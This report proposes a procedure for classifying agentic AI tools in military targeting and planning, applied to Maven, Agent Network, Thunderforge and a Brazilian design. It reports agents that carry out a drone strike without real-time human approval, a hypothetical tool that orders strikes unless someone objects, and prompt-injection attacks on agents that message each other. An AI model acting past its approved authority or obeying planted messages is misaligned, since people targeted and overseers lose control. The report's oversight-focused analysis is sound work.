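Richard and colleagues start from four properties that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described in 1995 as a "weak notion" of agency. Autonomy means the system operates without direct human intervention and controls its own actions and internal state. Reactivity means it perceives changes around it and responds. Pro-activeness means it takes the initiative towards an objective. Social ability means it communicates with people or other software.

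Pro-activeness is usually the faculty that separates agentic tools from non-agentic ones. The headquarters rule that sends every battery an aircraft warning has the other three faculties, but it isn't pro-active because it has no objective that it could pursue another way if the first attempt failed.

For testing, Richard and colleagues turn these faculties into seven more concrete properties. The last column below lists evidence an official could look for, and is not part of their list.

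| Property | Meaning | Evidence in the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Context carries over between sessions and between operators | Notes that remain after a session ends |
| Objective flexibility | The tool adjusts its priorities as the situation changes, without explicit instructions | A task list that the tool can reorder or extend |
| Expanding integration | The set of databases, platforms and functions can grow after certification | A way to connect new sources without a new review |
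| Open-ended action space | Designers cannot list in advance every action the tool's reasoning may produce | General functions, such as running code or writing free text to other units |
| Proactive information seeking | The tool decides which sources to query | Searches in the log that no person typed |
| Accumulated non-determinism | Variation at each step feeds into the next | Different results from repeated runs with the same starting point |
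| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | One agent assigns tasks to others, often in ordinary language | Subagents, and the messages between them |

The main advantage of this test is that an official can apply it using logs and settings, without relying on the supplier's description. It also separates tools that need different kinds of testing, which is why Richard and colleagues wrote the list.

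It is harder to use as a definition because the paper sets no minimum number of properties for a tool to count as agentic. The paper excludes simpler tools, such as rule-based programs and single-turn chatbots, to limit the scope of its study of testing, so their exclusion does not mean they are harmless. A memory setting is enough to bring a chatbot back within that scope.

Researchers also disagree about whether rule-based programs are agents. In the tradition that Lassiter and Bent survey, a program that matches conditions to actions is a "reactive" agent. The other two common designs are deliberative agents, which reason over a model of the world, and hybrids that combine both approaches. The battery-warning rule is therefore an agent in that literature, but it falls outside the study by Richard and colleagues.

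Better measurement would not settle this. Lassiter and Bent describe "agenticness" as a matter of degree on five dimensions (interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time) and collect benchmarks for each. Most of those benchmarks measure skill. The Tool Dexterity Index, for example, adds one point for each optimal use of a tool, subtracts one for misuse and half a point for overlooking a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that kept choosing the wrong tool would score badly, but it would be just as agentic and might be more worrying.

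A narrower test is easier to apply. A tool is agentic if, during a task, a model's output determines which step comes next. A chatbot that always runs one search and then answers is non-agentic, but it becomes agentic if its model can read the results and decide to search again. This test follows Anthropic's definition fairly closely and classifies most tools as Richard and colleagues do, though it counts a single-answer chatbot with memory as non-agentic. An official should still record that the chatbot has memory, because it changes later answers.

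### What the tool may do without approval

CSIS argues that asking whether a system has the features of an agent is the wrong starting point for defence. It distinguishes an "internalist" view, which locates agency inside the model, from a "relational" one, in which agency comes from the way people, software and institutions work together. On the relational view, an official needs to know which decisions a headquarters has handed over. CSIS proposes six questions, which can be tried on the agent that looked for signs of a river crossing:

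- Place in the workflow: does it generate options, pass on information or carry out decisions? It supplies intelligence before the planners write their options.
- Authority: what can it start by itself? It may search sighting reports and radio intercepts, but an officer must approve a request for new drone footage.
- Teaming: does it work with people, with other agents or with both? One analyst uses it, and it has no subagents.
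- Accountability: who is responsible when it acts? The head of the intelligence section answers for what it reports.
- Time: how do earlier design choices and processes shape what it produces? Engineers decided months ago which databases to connect, so a source they left out will not appear tonight.
- Human practice: which routines does it disrupt? Junior analysts may stop reading the raw reports.

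The authority question is the most useful for a restriction, because a commander can grant or withdraw authority. An official can usually answer this question and the workflow question before buying the tool. The effect on human practice becomes visible only after weeks of use, and the headquarters has to decide accountability because it isn't a property of the software. An officer could therefore answer all six questions and have a good description of the tool but no classification. CSIS leaves the categories to a joint effort by the Defense Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House budget office.

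The brief also says that low-autonomy advisory tools may need less comprehensive evaluation. That is reasonable for a spelling aid, but it fits poorly with the brief's own example of a "simple planning assistant" that changes the planning cycle and reduces debate among the staff. CSIS partly addresses this problem by asking for studies of how the tools affect decision quality and accountability in both cases.

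There is a scale for authority too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. Defence officials tend to offer human approval as evidence that a machine has little autonomy, but an agent whose user merely approves is on the fourth of these five levels. The scale also allows the user to be another AI system, so any military version would have to specify that the approver is a person.

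The list of permissions has to describe effects, because function names reveal too little. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a force-allocation tool proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A permission to "reassign units" would cover both. The tool's real authority is whatever its connected functions let it do, including things the commander never meant to authorise.

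### Which stage of a decision it automates

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. Richard and colleagues draw on this scheme, among others, to describe what agents do.

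The scheme suits military staffs because it resembles the way they already divide their work. At the river, software that steers a drone towards the wood acquires information, and software that labels the bridging vehicles analyses it. Software that ranks three courses of action helps make the decision, and software that transmits the fire order carries it out. The scheme applies equally well to a 1980s expert system and a modern agent, and an official can use it to describe a tool without deciding whether the tool is intelligent.

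Agents, however, do not stay within one function. The river agent alternates between analysing information and acquiring more before anyone sees a result, so an official who records it under "analysis" overlooks that it also chooses its sources. This mistake is easy to make because acquiring information looks like the least serious of the four functions.

The scheme also doesn't cover who may authorise what. Richard and colleagues criticise the cycles that armed forces use to describe command, such as John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, because they follow a single decision-maker and leave out the boundaries of authority and the exchanges between levels of command. The same is true of the four stages. A tool that writes a suggestion on a screen and one that reserves the aircraft can both "select an action".

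Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that such models of automation, which are based on human information processing, may not describe behaviour in complex systems. They find the gap between the models' predictions and real life frustrating, and think research should move away from constrained, artificial situations. Their objection is to prediction, so an official can still use the four stages to describe where software enters a decision. But it would be unwise to conclude from the stage alone that officers will notice the tool's mistakes.

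### What happens if the tool is wrong

A rule-maker can also leave agency out and classify tools by the harm they could do, much as the rescinded Biden framework did. A more recent attempt is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. The bill defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in words close to those of Directive 3000.09, but it does not define agents.

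The bill instead creates a class of "high-consequence" applications. The secretary of defense would have to include AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, expressly including intelligence fusion and target recommendation. The class also covers AI used to select targets for nuclear weapons, cyber operations with effects outside the department's networks, autonomous weapons, and certain analysis of people within the United States. A final category, left to the secretary, covers any application that presents a material risk of death, unlawful use of force or major mission failure if the system malfunctions, is misused, or operates outside approved limits.

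An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each application in writing before operational use. The official would first make sure that the department had completed realistic testing and a legal review, and had set up fallback procedures, logging and continuous monitoring, as appropriate to the application. Congress would normally receive notice 15 days before the first deployment of each category.

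This test covers dangerous tools that are not agentic. A statistical classifier that mistakes a school bus for a bridging vehicle can contribute to the same deaths as an agent that makes the same mistake. The test also remains useful as software changes, because a target recommendation is still a target recommendation whatever produces it.

A test based on a list depends heavily on the list's wording. The definition in the Senate bill mentions military decision support in time-sensitive operations, but the mandatory categories do not. A tool that plans an evacuation under fire, with no part in lethal targeting, could therefore go uncovered unless the secretary chose to designate it. "Intelligence fusion", on the other hand, could be read broadly enough to cover any map that shows radar tracks beside satellite images.

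Classifying tools by consequence also does not show what is likely to go wrong. The bill would put a database query and an agent in the same class if both support lethal targeting, even though the analyst knows exactly what the query searched and has to reconstruct what the agent did. The words "as appropriate to the application" would let an approving official treat the two differently, but the official would need to know how each one works.

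### When mechanism and permission disagree

How a tool works is separate from what it is allowed to do. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability and operating environment. Developers can give a very capable agent almost no authority, or give a simple script a great deal. Everyday software already includes all four combinations of high or low capability and high or low authority.

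| | A person approves every outside effect | The tool causes outside effects without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | A spell-checker underlines a word, and the writer decides whether to change it | A bank pays the rent by standing order on the first of each month |
| The tool chooses its steps | A travel assistant plans its own searches and compares flights, and the traveller books one | A travel assistant discovers that a flight is cancelled, picks another and pays for it |

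The two travel assistants could use the same model, search functions and control loop, but only the second has permission to spend money. The standing order involves no judgment, but it moves money every month, even after the tenant has moved out.

An "outside effect" here is anything that reaches another person or system, or that uses a resource somebody else might need. Without a limit like this, the left-hand column would contain no agents, because every agent starts searches that nobody individually approved. Reading a stored report normally has no outside effect. Redirecting a drone also gathers information, but it has an outside effect because the drone stops watching whatever it was watching before.

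Each combination needs a different safeguard. Users of the spell-checker only need to know how often it is wrong. For the standing order, someone has to inspect the rule and be able to cancel it. The assistant that only compares flights can still restrict the traveller's choice, even though the traveller makes the booking, because it compiles the list of options. If it never searched one airline, the traveller will not discover the omission by approving a flight from the list. The traveller needs an independent check, such as a search on a different site. The assistant that can also pay needs the same check and a spending limit that the surrounding software enforces.

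An official who used only the mechanism test would put the two travel assistants in one class and regulate them identically. An official who used only the authority test would put the comparing assistant in the same class as the spell-checker. A headquarters needs to know both how a tool works and what it has the authority to do, and each test leaves out one of these.

### A category or a scale

Commanders and lawyers have good reasons to want a yes-or-no answer to whether a tool is agentic. An order that forbids agentic tools from sending anything to a firing unit is short enough for a duty officer to remember. An inspector can check compliance, and a supplier knows before bidding whether the extra requirements apply. Directive 3000.09 works this way, since classifying a system as an autonomous weapon system triggers the senior review.

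The drawback of a single line is that similar tools on either side of it receive very different treatment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that the field has no standard way to grade the autonomy of agents. It warns that without gradations, rules will apply identical standards to very different agents and create either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. It contrasts agents that execute predefined workflows, which may need little oversight, with agents that act independently. A single line also encourages suppliers to design around it. For example, a supplier could make the user click "continue" between steps and claim that the person, not the model, decides what happens next.

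A scale is more accurate but harder to enforce. Two assessors can agree on everything a tool does and still disagree about whether it belongs at level three or level four, particularly if one of them works for the supplier. Combining ratings into one score causes another problem. If an assessor averaged a tool's ratings on the five dimensions that Lassiter and Bent use, a tool with an excellent memory and no power to act might get the same score as one with a poor memory that can send orders.

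The better compromise is to ask several yes-or-no questions and keep the answers separate. Can the tool redirect a sensor without approval? Can it write to the target list, or message a unit outside the headquarters? An administrator can answer each question from the tool's settings, and a commander can forbid any of these actions without deciding what counts as an agent. The graded descriptions go into the file for testers and lawyers to use. The commander loses the convenience of a one-word label, but a line such as "chooses its own steps, sends nothing, high consequence" is nearly as short and gives an officer much more information.

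### A decision procedure

The procedure below combines these tests. Steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 adapt published material. The dividing line in step 2, the way step 7 combines the answers, and the order of the steps are this report's synthesis, and none of the sources proposes them. No armed force is known to have tried the procedure, so an office that adopts it should expect to adjust it.

1. Describe the configuration. Record the model, data access, tools, memory, triggers and permissions. CSIS wants vendors to supply "agent capability sheets", which would provide much of this, but an administrator should confirm the permissions on the installed system. If the supplier calls the product agentic, continue. If the supplier calls it an assistant, a database or a dashboard, continue as well.

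2. Decide whether it is agentic. During a task, does a model's output determine which step comes next? If so, record the tool as agentic. If a person or a fixed program always sets the sequence, record it as non-agentic. A "continue" button does not count as setting the sequence if the user normally presses it without choosing among alternatives.

3. List the agentic properties. Note which of the seven in the list by Richard and colleagues the tool has, and the evidence for each. Do this for non-agentic tools too, because a chatbot or a classifier may still retain information or gain new data sources. Do not add the properties up.

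4. List what it may do without approval. For everything it can start, change or send, describe the effect on other people and systems. Name the person who approves the action or can stop it. Include searches, and mark separately those that redirect a sensor or use another unit's resources.

5. Mark the stages of the decision. Note whether the tool acquires information, analyses it, selects among options or carries out an action. Mark every stage that applies, and note whether it moves back and forth between them before a person sees the result.

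6. Ask what happens if it is wrong. The categories in the Senate bill are a usable checklist even though they are not law. Assume that the approving officer misses the error. Otherwise the answer already relies on a safeguard that nobody has examined yet.

7. Combine the answers without averaging them. Write one line with three parts: whether the tool chooses its own steps, which outside effects it can cause without approval, and whether the consequences of error are high or ordinary. Let the second part determine what the restriction forbids and the third determine who must approve the tool and how thoroughly to test it. If the tool chooses its own steps, require a log of its sources and an independent check of anything important. If the assessors disagree about a part, record the more cautious answer until somebody produces evidence against it.

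Suppose a brigade's supply office uses a rule that orders fuel whenever a depot falls below a set level. The rule is non-agentic, it sends orders without approval, and in peacetime an error does little harm. During the river operation the same rule would be high-consequence, because tanks without fuel cannot hold the near bank. The office then replaces the rule with software that reads unit reports, forecasts demand and decides which depot to draw on. The permission to send orders and the consequences of error are unchanged, but the new tool chooses its own steps. The supply officer now also needs to see which reports the software read, and should call at least one depot before relying on the forecast.

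## Apply the test to fielded and planned tools

Suppose the headquarters at the river buys a target-nomination tool built on a language model, and its administrators can configure it in four ways. The supplier, model and on-screen name are the same in all four.

| Configuration | What it does | Chooses its own steps | Outside effects without approval | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers an analyst's question from one fixed database, in one turn | No | None | High |
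| B | When asked, plans its own searches across several databases and drafts a ranked target list | Yes | None | High |
| C | Runs continuously, sends officers options they did not request, and can redirect a surveillance drone to check a lead | Yes | Interrupts officers and moves a drone | High |
| D | Does what C does, and sends a strike order unless someone objects in time | Yes | Those of C, and orders a strike | High |

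The last column is the same for all four tools because the procedure assumes that the approving officer misses the error, so a mistake by any of them could end in a strike on the wrong vehicle. If A answered questions about leave regulations instead, its entry would be "ordinary". All four need thorough testing and a senior official's approval, and the two middle columns determine what a restriction has to cover.

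### Why A and D are easy

In configuration A, a fixed program runs one search of the vehicle-sighting database for each analyst's question and passes the results to the model, which writes a reply. The tool keeps no memory and starts only when asked a question. The model's output never determines the next step, so A is non-agentic. It has none of the seven properties that Richard and colleagues list, and the only stage it automates is analysing information. It can still do harm. If the reply mentions three bridging vehicles where the database records one, an analyst in a hurry may nominate all three. But testers can give it several hundred questions with known answers and count the mistakes, and the analyst can open the records behind any reply. Its file entry is "fixed steps, no outside effects, high consequence".

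Configuration D automates all four stages. It looks for vehicles, analyses what it finds, picks a target and orders a battery to fire unless an officer objects within, say, three minutes. An assessor can test whether those three minutes amount to human approval, as a supplier might claim, by asking what happens if nobody answers. If the duty officer is on the telephone, the battery still receives the order, so the officer is on the loop and D orders strikes without approval.

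Lawyers could still argue about D's legal category. If the order goes to a launcher that fires on receipt, the two together are an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09. If it goes to a gun crew, someone could argue that the crew are the operators, though they would be obeying an order that no officer gave. Either way, D's entry reads "chooses its own steps, moves drones and orders strikes, high consequence". Such a tool is plausible. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a trial in California in which linked agents from the start-up Scout AI planned and carried out a drone strike on an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention.

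Assessors agree on how to classify A and D because, for each tool, how it works and what it may do lead to the same answer. An assessor who asked only one of the two questions would still classify both tools correctly.

### Why B and C are disputed

Configuration B waits for a request, such as "which vehicles should we strike to stop the crossing?" The model then decides which databases to search, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It is therefore agentic, and it has at least two of the seven properties, since it seeks information by itself and a second run may produce a different list. But it can't write to the shared target list, message a unit or move a sensor, so its draft has no effect unless someone reads it.

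People who judge a tool by what it can do will see B as a search engine. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from a Canadian peace research group, separates tools that suggest from agents that act, and B would count as a tool that suggests. An article in Military Strategy Magazine defines agentic staff processing as letting machines make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective. By that definition B could be agentic, depending on whether drafting a list counts as a staff decision.

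It probably does, because of what the draft leaves out. Suppose the databases hold 60 vehicle sightings near the river, and B opens 25 of them and ranks eight vehicles. The officer can reject any of the eight, but can't overrule B's choice to skip the other 35 sightings without knowing B made it. A staff captain who had set those 35 aside would have to explain why. B's entry should read "chooses its own steps, no outside effects, high consequence". To safeguard the evidence, B has to log which sources it opened, and an analyst has to check the top targets against something B did not select, such as the raw drone video.

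Much of the argument over whether B is agentic is about the rules that come with the label. If an order bans agentic tools from targeting, a programme office that finds B useful has a strong incentive to call it a search assistant. But if the label requires only a log and an independent check, the office loses little by accepting it.

C chooses its own steps, so the dispute is over how much its outside effects matter. An officer who wants C will argue that the drone is unarmed, that Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, and that looking at something harms nobody. The officer who allocates drones will ask what the drone was watching before C moved it. If it was covering the road on which a friendly company is withdrawing, the program has removed that company's warning of an ambush to confirm a lead about bridging vehicles. The enemy may also see the drone arrive over the wood and move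 the vehicles.

A commander can separately permit C to interrupt officers with options and to move drones. Without the drone permission, C still scans continuously and interrupts officers, but it doesn't use anyone else's equipment. The commander can also limit drone use in advance, for example by letting C use only drones with no assigned task, for at most 15 minutes. C would still act without approval of each flight, so the file should record the permission, its limits and the name of the officer who set them. The entry for C as first described reads "chooses its own steps, interrupts officers and moves drones, high consequence".

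Palantir, the company that builds Maven, has demonstrated a tool that falls between B and C. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarises Wired's account of the demonstration videos. In one, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity without being asked, as C would. The analyst then questions a chatbot about the enemy unit, can request a reconnaissance drone, and asks for courses of action to send to a commander. A person still sends the drone, but one change of permission would move the tool to C.

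### Maven Smart System

Maven needs more than one entry because it is a platform on which people run many tools. CSIS gives the fullest public account of Maven's parts, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The entries in the right-hand column below are provisional because they come from applying the procedure to those descriptions.

| Part of Maven | Public description | Provisional entry |
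|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Labels possible targets in drone and satellite imagery | Fixed steps, marks a user's screen, high consequence |
| Asset recommendation | Proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons for a strike | Probably fixed steps, no outside effects, high consequence |
| Strike ordering | A user orders the strike in the same interface | A person's action, provided no software can start the same function |
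| Maven Threads | Answers questions and performs analyses using documents that a user uploads | Like A, unless the model can decide to search further |
| Maven Agent Studio | Provides interactive assistants with an organisation's information and tools | Like B or C, depending on the tools |
| Maven Logic | Lets staff build functions on a language model without writing code | None until somebody builds a function |

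The tools in the bottom two rows matter most because a headquarters can use them to make others that Palantir never described. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, did this during the war with Iran. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command put data scientists on its operations floor and told them to deliver a working first version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 apps in two weeks. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* adds that about half are still in use, and notes that all these figures come from one official's interview with one outlet.

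One of the apps reads incoming State Department cables, picks out those that might affect the command, such as restrictions on flying over a country, and writes its own reports. Like C, it runs without a request, but a fixed program can do that too. If the software summarises every new cable in the same way, it is non-agentic, and if its model decides which cables or databases to read next, it is agentic. It is unclear from Vincent's account which of these the app does. The app's consequences depend on how people use it. Using a summary to help an adviser choose what to read is ordinary, but if planners route aircraft from the summary without opening the cable, an error could turn a flight back.

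A senior Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 people now use Maven, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An agreement that took effect on 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Marines have already replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists newer uses in supply, force readiness and budgeting, where an error usually matters less than in targeting. NATO declared its own version fully ready in June. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters.

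The public record does not show which language models Maven now runs. Anthropic's Claude powered these features at first. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that a Marine colonel told Janes in March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it. Two headquarters with the same product may therefore need different entries on the first line of the file. There is also no public list of what Maven's agents may change without approval, which is needed to tell whether any of them resembles C. The Vanguard USA also mentions AI Hivemind, a Palantir product inside Maven that coordinates and retrains agents. Neither the retraining data nor the identity of the person who approves the result is public.

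### Agent Network

Agent Network is the Pentagon project closest to configuration C, because its agents scan continuously and offer commanders options unasked. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise those options within seconds. They name Palantir and Lumbra, a firm that supplies software for coordinating agents, as contractors. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The cautious entry is "chooses its own steps, sends commanders options unasked, other outside effects unknown, high consequence". Even "chooses its own steps" is inferred from the word "agents", because the department has not published how the software works.

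The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, it rules out D. The agents may still be able to redirect a drone, add an entry to a shared target list or message a unit, since a tool could do all three without selecting or striking a target in the Pentagon's sense. The meaning of "select" is also uncertain, since a list of options that names particular vehicles comes close to target selection as Directive 3000.09 defines it. The assurance would be more informative if the department listed the actions that need a person's approval.

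Other official descriptions are looser. The Pentagon AI office's site, AI.mil, describes the project's scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That fits badly with the idea of a tool that only presents options, though it does not directly contradict the assurance, since software can carry out parts of a strike that an officer has ordered, such as passing coordinates to a battery. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that work will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that people will have supervisory roles. Supervising usually means being on the loop, whereas the June announcement promises that people will be in charge of every decision, which means being in the loop. Both can be true if the agents gather information unsupervised and a commander approves each strike, but nobody outside the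 department can confirm that they work this way.

Officials promised rigorous testing but did not publish the tests, the results or the conditions under which they would switch an agent off. It is also unclear whether any of the three commands uses Agent Network in real operations yet. An assessor at one of these commands should ask for the list of functions the agents can call, which would be enough to answer most of these questions in an afternoon.

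### Thunderforge

Thunderforge helps staffs write and test plans and does not look for targets. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to build it, with Microsoft supplying a language model and Anduril a software platform. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) lists the functions the military wanted: summarising large volumes of information, drafting plans and orders, automatically wargaming courses of action and comparing their risks. Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use it in its Pacific Sentry exercise that June, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

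*Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, beSpacific's extract of an early IEEE Spectrum account, describes several agents that criticise a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and combine their analyses. Later versions were to query internal databases and run simulations. That makes Thunderforge agentic, and coordination between agents is one of the seven properties. No public description gives it the power to issue the orders it drafts. It is closest to B, with the entry "chooses its own steps, no known outside effects, high consequence".

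Assessors might reasonably disagree about the last part. Planning is not on the Senate bill's list of high-consequence uses unless it includes targeting, and a campaign plan passes through many hands over weeks. But Bryce Goodman, who led the project, warned in the same article that a model can produce a convincing plan which, on closer reading, sends a warship through Australia. Any staff officer would catch that error. It would be harder to spot that a plan assumes a port can unload twice as many ships as it really can, and that mistake could strand a division. The cautious rating is "high" until somebody shows that reviewers find such errors.

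Dan Tadross of Scale AI told IEEE Spectrum that Thunderforge's design moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where the operator can judge the options generated. In the usual sense of those terms, this understates the operator's control over the result. A planner who picks among options is in the loop for the plan, and the system does not adopt one if the planner does nothing. The planner does, however, no longer approve the intermediate steps, such as which assumptions go into each simulation. A rule-maker who classified Thunderforge by the phrase "on the loop" would group it with D.

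The newest public claims are about speed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an item in Breaking Defense, says that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent testing, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The same figure appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the company's eBook. The tester is identified only as a leading defence research organisation, so outsiders cannot check who took part or how quality was judged. Even if the figure is right, it does not affect how the tool is classified. The useful missing facts are whether Thunderforge can save a plan into the systems that other staffs work from, and what the "automated workflows" in the contract announcement may start by themselves.

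### A Brazilian design

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Brazil's navy, army and air force. An orchestrating agent divides each request into tasks and passes them to specialised agents, each limited to certain tools and data. The agents would analyse the situation, study the feasibility of purchases and other long-term choices, and suggest countermeasures. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect, and the design excludes autonomous kinetic or offensive action.

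Agents' permissions vary with the setting. In administrative work, agents have the most freedom to query data but may only produce reports. At the strategic level, they may produce analyses and scenarios. At the operational level, they may correlate information and propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. At the tactical level, they may see live sensor data but may only raise alerts and make suggestions.

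The design is agentic throughout. When an officer asks it for a route or a list of priorities, it works like B. When it monitors the situation and flags a new contact unprompted, it acts on its own initiative like C, but it can't redirect a drone as C can because its unprompted actions are limited to alerts and suggestions. For anything that supports operations, its entry is "chooses its own steps, sends alerts, high consequence." Although the design is only a concept, it is easier to classify than Agent Network because Braga and colleagues specify where approval is mandatory.

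Sorting permissions by setting can give agents too much latitude where errors would be serious. Braga and colleagues count logistics data as non-sensitive and place it in administrative work, where agents have the most latitude. A wrong fuel report during the river operation would have serious consequences, even if it came from an agent that could only write reports. Officials who adapt the scheme should let the consequences of an error override the setting.

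Braga and colleagues have not yet built a prototype of the proposal. They plan to test one in a simulated joint exercise, where they would measure, among other things, how often officers override the recommendations and how long approval takes. They acknowledge that agents become less reliable over long sequences of steps. It is unknown whether any of the three services intends to adopt the design, or how the approval gate would work in existing command systems.

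### How a classification goes wrong

A supplier or programme office can call a chatbot an agent. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the department's GenAI.mil portal had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) gives two examples, a tool that searches the U.S. Code and one that gives guidance on the law of armed conflict. Both could be chatbots with a document search attached, like A. Some of the others may well choose their own steps, but an assessor cannot tell how many from the total.

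This error is quick to spot in the logs. If every question leads to one search and one reply, and the permissions allow only reading, the tool is a chatbot, whatever it is called. If the label isn't corrected, a restriction on agents would apply to thousands of harmless tools. Officials would then issue hundreds of waivers, and a real agent could get one too. An intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* already expects that governing all the department's agents will be nearly impossible.

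An update can also make a correct classification wrong. Suppose B's supplier adds a feature that saves each draft straight into the headquarters' shared target list. Analysts welcome the change because they used to copy the entries by hand, and the model and screen look the same as before. But B can now change something outside itself, so "no outside effects" is false. An administrator can spot this by comparing the installed system's permissions with those in the file. Another sign is a target-list entry whose recorded author is a service account, the identity that software uses to log in, with no officer's name beside it.

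The same could happen to a planning tool. If a supplier let software like Thunderforge distribute the orders it drafts, as Farnell and Coffey propose in their Belfer Center paper, the tool would no longer resemble B, even if it still used the same model.

The hardest error to see comes from connecting two tools. Suppose the river headquarters has long had a simple rule that sends the nearest free drone to whatever is at the top of the shared target list. The rule is filed as "fixed steps, moves drones", and the official who approved it assumed that a person wrote the list. After the update, B writes to the list, so B and the rule together can do what C does with a drone, although nobody has approved C. If software then labels vehicles in the drone's video, and B counts each label as a new sighting, a hay trailer can move up the ranking on evidence that B caused the drone to collect.

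Maven already allows such connections. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March in which an agent received drone detections and recommended next steps. In a news story reposted on SoylentNews, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the Pentagon's mapping agency, describes a plan to send combatant commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June, with "no human hands" involved in sending it. It is unclear from the public record whether the plan went ahead. If it did, any tool that starts work when one of those reports arrives belongs to the same chain.

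Connected tools are also easier to attack. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on agents that exchange messages, such as planting false instructions in those messages, succeeded up to 100% of the time where safeguards were inadequate. An assessor should therefore treat two tools as one configuration whenever the output of one starts the other without a person in between, and list everything the pair can do. Logs of connected tools show drone taskings seconds after a change to the list, often when no analyst was logged in. An administrator can find the connection before any drone is tasked this way by checking which other programs read each tool's output.

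## Check whether the human approval is a real decision

A rule that requires only a human in the loop treats an officer's approval of a target nomination the same whether the officer studied the target for an hour or for five seconds. Such a rule does not restrict the tool itself, because a person must approve its recommendation before a strike. Nobody has to show how often the tool errs or review it as a weapon, so the person who approves is the main protection against its mistakes, and sometimes the only one.

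Lawyers make the same argument about particular tools. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes the legal scholar Tal Mimran on Gospel, software that suggests buildings for the Israeli army to attack. Mimran calls Gospel a decision-support tool rather than a decision-making system because commanders may disregard its recommendations. He would still treat it as a means of warfare, which matters for legal review. His argument depends on commanders having the time and evidence to disregard a recommendation, which a legal classification cannot establish.

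### Judgment and control

US Directive 3000.09 sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Diplomats and campaigners at the UN talks on autonomous weapons more often speak of "meaningful human control", and most militaries require some level of it, according to the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025).

Under the American wording, a weapon meets the standard if its design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment, even long before the shot, and nobody has to show afterwards that they did. "Control" suggests something more continuous, such as understanding what a system is doing and being able to change it, but states have not agreed how much is enough. Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful when a person supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in real time, or approves a target that an opaque neural network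 proposed. Two governments could answer differently and both claim to meet a standard of meaningful control.

If an officer at the river headquarters approves a vehicle from configuration B's ranked list, an assessor applying the judgment standard would ask whether the officer weighed the vehicle's value, the houses nearby and the commander's purpose. Under the control standard, the assessor would also ask whether the officer could find out why B ranked the vehicle so high and which sightings it never opened. Neither standard sets a minimum for how much the officer must weigh or be able to find out. In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Paul Lushenko, who lectures at George Washington University, considers both concepts open to interpretation.

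For a tool that only advises, "judgment" is probably the more useful word, because the tool takes no action that anyone could stop. The risk is that the officer's decision becomes a formality. But a headquarters can claim without evidence that its officers exercise judgment, so an assessor needs specific signs of it to look for.

### Five things to check

| Check | Question for the headquarters | Warning sign |
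|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | How many minutes does a reviewer have for each nomination in the busiest hour? | Most approvals follow within seconds of the nomination |
| Evidence | Can the reviewer open a source that the tool neither produced nor selected? | Everything on the reviewer's screen came from the tool |
| Power to refuse | What happens to an officer who rejects ten nominations in a row, or asks for another hour? | Nobody has refused in weeks, or the unit has a daily target to meet |
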